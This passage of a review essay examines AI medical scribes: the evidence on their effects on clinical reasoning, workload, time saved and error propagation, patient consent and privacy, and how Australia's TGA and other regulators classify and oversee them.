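Even a perfect note might have a drawback if the doctor thinks less about the patient because a machine wrote it. In 2019, Quiroz and colleagues in Sydney acknowledged the argument from critics of automation that writing notes helps clinicians structure their thoughts, think critically and reflect. The group replied that a well-designed scribe could bring the focus back to the patient and to clinical reasoning, and asked that evaluations measure the effect on quality of care.

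By 2026 Coiera took the objection more seriously. In their editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call the note a "cognitive artifact that supports clinical reasoning". They say a clinician summarising a visit is also deciding what matters and testing hypotheses. They ask whether scribes free clinicians' attention or change how clinicians normally think.

The one result they offer comes from Y-KNOT, a project at Severance Hospital in Seoul. According to the editorial, experts judged that about one in six of its AI-written pre-anaesthetic assessments had a negative impact on clinical decision-making. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* that two physicians each rated 100 drafts. They judged the impact negative in 33 of the 200 ratings (16.5%), absent in 98 and positive in 69. The "one in six" is a share of ratings, so the number of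 drafts that at least one physician rated negative could be anywhere from 17 to 33.

Y-KNOT is weak evidence for the worry about thinking. The software drafts from existing hospital records rather than from a conversation, so it isn't a scribe in the usual sense. It used a small language model, chosen partly for cost and speed. The physicians rated the drafts before the hospital put the system into use, with no human-written assessments for comparison. Most importantly, they judged whether a draft's content would influence a decision for better or worse. The harm a misleading draft can do is separate from what a doctor loses by not writing the note, which the study did not test.

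Five of the 17 doctors in the Toronto study said they remembered patients less well since using a scribe. One said they used to get the whole picture within 15 seconds of rereading their own notes, but couldn't do this with notes the scribe had written. Typing during the visit had also helped this doctor notice when they had forgotten some questions, because the note looked too short. With a scribe, a doctor may not notice the gap until after the patient has left. A clinician in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reported sometimes having a new insight about a patient while writing the note.

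The same Toronto interviews support the opposite view. Ten of the 17 doctors said they could listen and engage better, and 12 said the scribe reduced their mental load. Two noticed more body language, such as a patient guarding a painful area. Some also explained their reasoning aloud so that the scribe would record it, which suggests that part of their thinking may move from typing to speaking. Speaking may not be a perfect substitute, though. Coiera and colleagues noted in 2018 that it uses the same working memory as problem solving, whereas an experienced typist can think more while entering data. Doctors also won't say everything aloud. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation and wrote down how worrying it was only afterwards.

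These are recollections from doctors who had mostly used a scribe for less than six months, and both effects could easily occur in the same person. The Yale trial comes closer to a direct test. After examining an actor playing a patient, 47 students wrote a note, then received an AI scribe's note of the same encounter and submitted a revised version. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored ten elements of each. The score for the assessment section, where the student interprets the findings, hardly changed (from 79.3 to 78.7 out of 100). The plan fell from 81.9 to 76.6, which could well be chance. The clearest decline was in the chief complaint, apparently because the AI notes usually left out how long the symptom had lasted.

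Talwalkar and colleagues saw no detriment to clinical reasoning, but they said this was probably because the students had to do their own thinking before they saw the AI's note. In a clinic, the AI's draft comes first. The trial shows that students can read an AI's note without making a good note of their own worse. A test of Coiera's question would have to compare doctors who write their notes with doctors who only edit them, looking at the diagnoses they make or what they remember a month later.

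The risk may be greater for trainees. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (2026) reports educators' fear of "never-skilling", in which students who get a scribe too early never learn to reason through a note. It recommends withholding scribes until students have shown they can write a note unaided. For qualified doctors, *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that the software should ask them to confirm or refine the key conclusions instead of filling these in automatically. This would meet Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's call to bring clinicians back into the "document-and-reason loop". It would also use up some of the time the scribe saves, though the assessment is probably the part of the note that most merits a doctor's time.

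### After the signature

Most studies of scribes assess only the draft note. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter responding to Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's editorial, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that safety research should follow the note after a clinician signs it. The note may be read by another clinician, copied into a later note or summarised in a referral letter. It may also be used for billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools. If a scribe leaves out breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. If the reason for a plan is missing, a later doctor may follow the plan without knowing why.

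Suppose the signed note of the man with the ramipril cough leaves out the instruction to stop ramipril. A specialist's letter then lists ramipril and losartan, and an AI summary of his record repeats the list. The three documents seem to confirm one another, although the error began with a single omission in the note. Taking both drugs raises the risk of kidney damage.

Sorin and Klang acknowledge that copying is an old problem in electronic records, where doctors have long pasted one another's mistakes. Their letter contains no data on whether errors from digital scribes spread further or do more harm. Reuse can also expose an error, for example when a pharmacist sees the two drugs together and phones the clinic, so they want studies to record whether an error was copied, whether anyone corrected it and whether it affected care.

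Such studies would need a record of what people said. Coiera and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that there would be pressure both to keep the raw recordings, so that later clinicians could reinterpret them, and to delete them, to limit legal risk. If a clinic deletes the audio and the transcript, a researcher who finds no mention of breathlessness in the note can't tell whether the scribe left it out or the patient never brought it up.

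## Use of AI scribes today, with its benefits, privacy problems and regulation

Clinicians adopted AI scribes without waiting for studies like these. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro say adoption was fast because the technology works well enough, relieves a burden that clinicians really feel, and has largely avoided regulation.

The usual figure for the share of Australian GPs who use AI scribes, 40%, comes from a poll of readers of newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP). *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that this was the share who said in November 2025 that they regularly used a scribe. The figure for August 2024 was 22%, according to *Off the Record*, a discussion paper from the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch. GPs who answer an online poll about scribes may well be keener on them than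 other GPs. Coiera has put the share at around 50%, but he included GPs who only planned to use one.

In the United States, about 30% of physician practices used AI scribes by September 2025, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*, though not every doctor in those practices need be a user. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians use AI, but this includes AI of any kind (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). *Beyond human ears*, the commentary behind the 30% figure, describes one large health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. That is only about 25 visits per physician a month, so many of them must have started late or used the scribe for a small part of their work.

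### Burden and time

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes, DAX Copilot and Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that task load, a questionnaire score from 0 to 400 for how demanding the work feels, fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives a confidence interval for DAX of 7.9 to 71.9 points, so the relief could be slight or considerable. Well-being scores also improved with both products. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, adds that both products still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The doctors necessarily knew whether software was writing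 their notes, so some of the relief they reported may have come from enthusiasm for a new tool.

The most striking drop in burnout comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study's design was weaker because it had no comparison group, and a quieter month could have had a similar effect. Kanaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, reviewed six real-world studies and found burnout unchanged.

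AI scribes seem to save clinicians a little time. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) followed clinicians at five US academic institutions and compared changes among those who adopted a scribe with changes among those who didn't. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their EHR time outside working hours did not change significantly, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. However, *Beyond human ears* cites a smaller study of 45 clinicians that found a 29.3% cut in after-hours work.

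Two other teams put observers in the consulting room instead of relying on the computer's time stamps. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) reports that documentation time for nine clinicians in Singapore fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the saving was 42.7 seconds per consultation, or about 18 minutes a day for a GP with 25 consultations. Neither study found shorter consultations. The Singapore clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the visit, up from 69.6%, but in the general practice study neither GPs nor patients noticed better communication. The GPs' notes grew longer, with more signs and plans but fewer symptoms.

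Pooled studies give conflicting estimates of how much AI scribes reduce documentation work. Reviewers express the effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups divided by the usual spread of results. *Beyond Time Saved*, from October 2026, cites a reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 across 14 studies, from a literature of generally low quality. The meta-analysis that covered the Lukac trial gives a reduction in documentation time of only 0.24, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

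Coiera told ABC Radio National's *The Health Report* that AI scribes "may not save time" but can reduce the burden of documentation and help prevent burnout, according to Macquarie University's *AI scribes in healthcare*. In the 2026 editorial, however, he and Fraile-Navarro wrote that scribes "likely save time" in the settings where researchers had tested them. The evidence falls somewhere between the two statements.

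They also wrote that researchers need to compare patients' clinical outcomes with a scribe and with other ways of taking notes, but none of these studies did so. Rotenstein's team assessed neither note quality nor clinical outcomes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). A multisite hospital study from September 2026 came a little closer because it assessed note quality along with documentation time and the experience of clinicians and patients. It found a lighter documentation burden, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026). But a patient can be happy with a visit even if the record lists the wrong dose. To find out whether scribes make such errors more or less common, researchers would have to follow patients after their visits and count events such as prescribing errors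 or missed follow-up appointments.

### Recordings and consent

In 2018 Coiera and colleagues expected recordings of consultations to create privacy and legal problems. Speech is hard to anonymise because a voice can identify the speaker. Developers would want the recordings to train their software, and a clinic would face legal consequences whether it kept the raw recording or deleted it.

Digital Rights Watch reviewed the policies of seven scribe companies in Australia and found that most, if not all, claim to delete the audio as soon as they have transcribed it. Deleting the audio leaves less for a hacker to steal, but the doctor can't replay it to check a doubtful word. Recording laws also still apply. According to Auld (2026), in *AI in health care*, even temporary processing counts as recording under Australian surveillance laws, and recording a consultation without consent is a crime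 in most states and territories.

Deleting the audio can also make a dispute about consent impossible to settle. A father told Digital Rights Watch that a GP had used a scribe during his young son's visit without asking, and that the note he later received recorded him as having agreed. A patient suing a large health system in Southern California alleges something similar. If these accounts are right, the notes contain false statements that protect the clinics, and a recording would be the best way to disprove them.

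Vendors differ on whether they train their models on consultation data. Heidi Health told Digital Rights Watch in writing that it doesn't use this data to fine-tune language models, even after removing identifying details. Many of the other companies state that they do train on personal information, or on data without names. Removing a name may not be enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify a person. Speech is hard to anonymise for much the same reason.

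Coiera told *The Health Report* that most of the tools used in Australia are designed to keep data securely onshore, though like any digital system they can be breached. Digital Rights Watch found that many companies promise local storage, but most also mention outside suppliers without making clear where those suppliers are. Officials warned in a briefing note, quoted by Attwooll, that some suppliers may not know their cloud platforms send data abroad. A vendor may therefore unknowingly misinform a clinic that asks where its data goes.

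Coiera also said that clinicians must inform patients directly and that a sign on the wall is not enough. Digital Rights Watch cites a waiting-room poster that read "by reading this, you understand that your consent is being given". The group also checked 60 medical providers that apparently used scribes. Only four explained this in their privacy policies, and 13 had no policy on their websites. Many of the 60 came from vendors' customer lists, so they may not be typical. Few patients read a privacy policy before seeing a doctor in any case.

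Ensuring that patients can refuse a scribe is harder than ensuring that they are told about it. A Melbourne psychiatrist turned away new patients who would not accept one. Digital Rights Watch calls this unlawful because consent given under such a condition isn't voluntary. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, tells patients that they can withdraw consent at any time and that the clinician should then offer another way of recording the visit.

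Some patients may agree to a scribe and then say less. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues (2025) in which patients were generally open to a scribe if it helped the clinician focus on them, but a "meaningful proportion" said they might withhold sensitive information if an always-listening device was in the room. In Singapore, none of the 39 patients surveyed after a visit with a scribe expressed discomfort. The difference may arise because Leiserowitz's team asked about a hypothetical visit, and people don't always do what they predict. But 39 is a small sample, and someone who has kept quiet about drinking or violence at home may not want to explain why on a form. Tests that compare the note with the recording would miss what patients withhold, because it was never said.

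### When a scribe is a medical device

The TGA classifies a scribe by what its maker intends it to do. A scribe that records, transcribes, summarises or drafts letters from what people said is an administrative tool. It becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, ranks patients by urgency, or draws its own clinical conclusions.

In a referral letter for the man with the ramipril cough, a scribe might write that the doctor suspects ramipril and has changed it to losartan. That is administrative, because the doctor said both things. If the software adds that he should have a chest X-ray, which nobody mentioned, that function makes it a medical device.

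A disclaimer like "not for diagnosis" doesn't stop a product with such a feature from counting as a medical device. Even software that only summarises becomes a device if its maker advertises it as a guide to diagnosis. Makers must enter devices in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling them. Software is exempt from this if it only gives recommendations to a clinician, shows how it reached them and doesn't analyse information from another medical device. The maker must still notify the TGA and meet its safety and performance requirements.

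In 2026 the TGA kept its test for when a scribe counts as a medical device, but began checking which products met it. Burge (2025), in *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, recounts that the agency had reported in July 2025 that, according to users, scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. It concluded that companies were "potentially" supplying them in breach of the law. The agency then reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them devices, the agency needed more information about two, and only two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The agency has since turned to enforcement, and Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* quotes an official who expected possible action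 within 12 months.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's third reason for fast adoption was that many scribes "skirt" the definition of a device. In Australia, however, most of the leading products probably already met the definition, and nobody had made their suppliers comply. The register contained no AI scribes when Digital Rights Watch wrote its paper.

### Is the line in the right place?

Sean Stevens, who chairs the RACGP's digital health group, thinks the existing framework is adequate. He told newsGP that a scribe should count as a device only if it helps to make diagnoses or recommends treatments, and that the most important thing is for the doctor to keep clinical oversight. He also warned against stifling innovation. Most participants in the TGA's 2025 review, including software developers, clinicians and consumer groups, also found the framework largely fit for purpose.

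Digital Rights Watch wants the TGA to register all scribes as devices, mainly because a summariser has to leave things out, and can leave out the wrong thing or make something up. NHS England took this view in guidance from June 2025, which requires any scribe that summarises to have at least Class 1 device status, and any that produces diagnoses to have Class 2a. The Australian Medical Association also wants scribes regulated as devices, and wants the law to set out developers' liability. Doctors are currently liable, and some GPs told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers would not cover malpractice caused by a scribe's errors.

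The stricter side has the better argument about harm. A missing allergy can hurt a patient as badly as a poor suggestion, and the doctor can at least see a suggestion and reject it. The TGA's rule also seems not to cover fabrication. A scribe that invents a normal chest examination has added clinical content that nobody stated, but the product still counts as administrative because its maker didn't intend it to do so. Stevens answers that the doctor will read the note, but that check is known to be imperfect.

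Registration may achieve less than its supporters hope, though. In Britain, manufacturers of Class 1 devices, the lowest-risk class, generally declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements. In Australia, a company whose scribe counts as a medical device can remove the feature that makes it one and keep selling the rest without registering it, even though the remaining product would write the same notes with the same omissions.

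### Rules for software that changes

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro put less weight on classification than on what happens after a product goes on sale. They say new rules may be needed "not because current systems are demonstrably unsafe, but because they are different". Regulators designed device rules for products that stay the same, but a scribe's language model may change. They also say that companies gain little by publishing safety data as long as no regulator demands it.

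They suggest three possible mechanisms. The first is surveillance after release, to keep checking how the product performs in real clinics. The second is mandatory reporting of incidents involving generative AI in medicine. The third is periodic re-evaluation as vendors update the underlying models. For example, a tester could run the same recorded consultations through the scribe after every update and count the errors again.

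Re-evaluation would fill a gap in the Australian rules. The TGA requires developers to reassess a product when a change might affect its intended purpose. Adding a button that offers "insights" would require reassessment, but switching to a new model that does the same job and leaves out more symptoms probably would not. The agency advises clinicians to check regularly that a scribe still performs as expected, but this is hard for a small practice without test recordings or a way to score them.

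Incident reporting looks weaker on its own. Few of the doctors in the study by Dai's team commented on their scribe. A legal duty might lead to more reports, but clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

On *The Health Report*, Coiera welcomed the TGA's guidance that scribes making clinical recommendations must meet the same standards of safety and effectiveness as other medical technologies. His own proposals would also cover scribes that make no recommendations.

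He and Fraile-Navarro had set out a broader way of judging such software in "AI as an ecosystem" (2024), where they argued for looking at the whole system around a generative AI tool as well as the tool itself. In the editorial they apply this to scribes with three tests:

- **Resilience** is how well care adapts when the scribe fails. If the service goes down in the middle of a morning clinic, doctors need to be able to go back to writing their own notes.
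- **Sustainability** concerns what happens when a cloud service changes or disappears, for instance because the vendor closes or raises its prices after a clinic has come to depend on it.
- **Service interactions** are the effects of better documentation on other parts of care. The patients who might withhold information are Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's own example.

These are questions more than measurements, and the editorial sets no threshold for any of them, but they cover effects that a study of notes or time would leave out, such as changes in billing. According to the Australian briefing note, some suppliers advertise a "30% revenue increase with no additional hours or patient consultations". The five US institutions gained only $167 a month per clinician, from seeing more patients. Without more patients or longer hours, a 30% rise would have to come largely from charging more for the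 same visits, and Australia's public insurance scheme would pay much of the extra cost.
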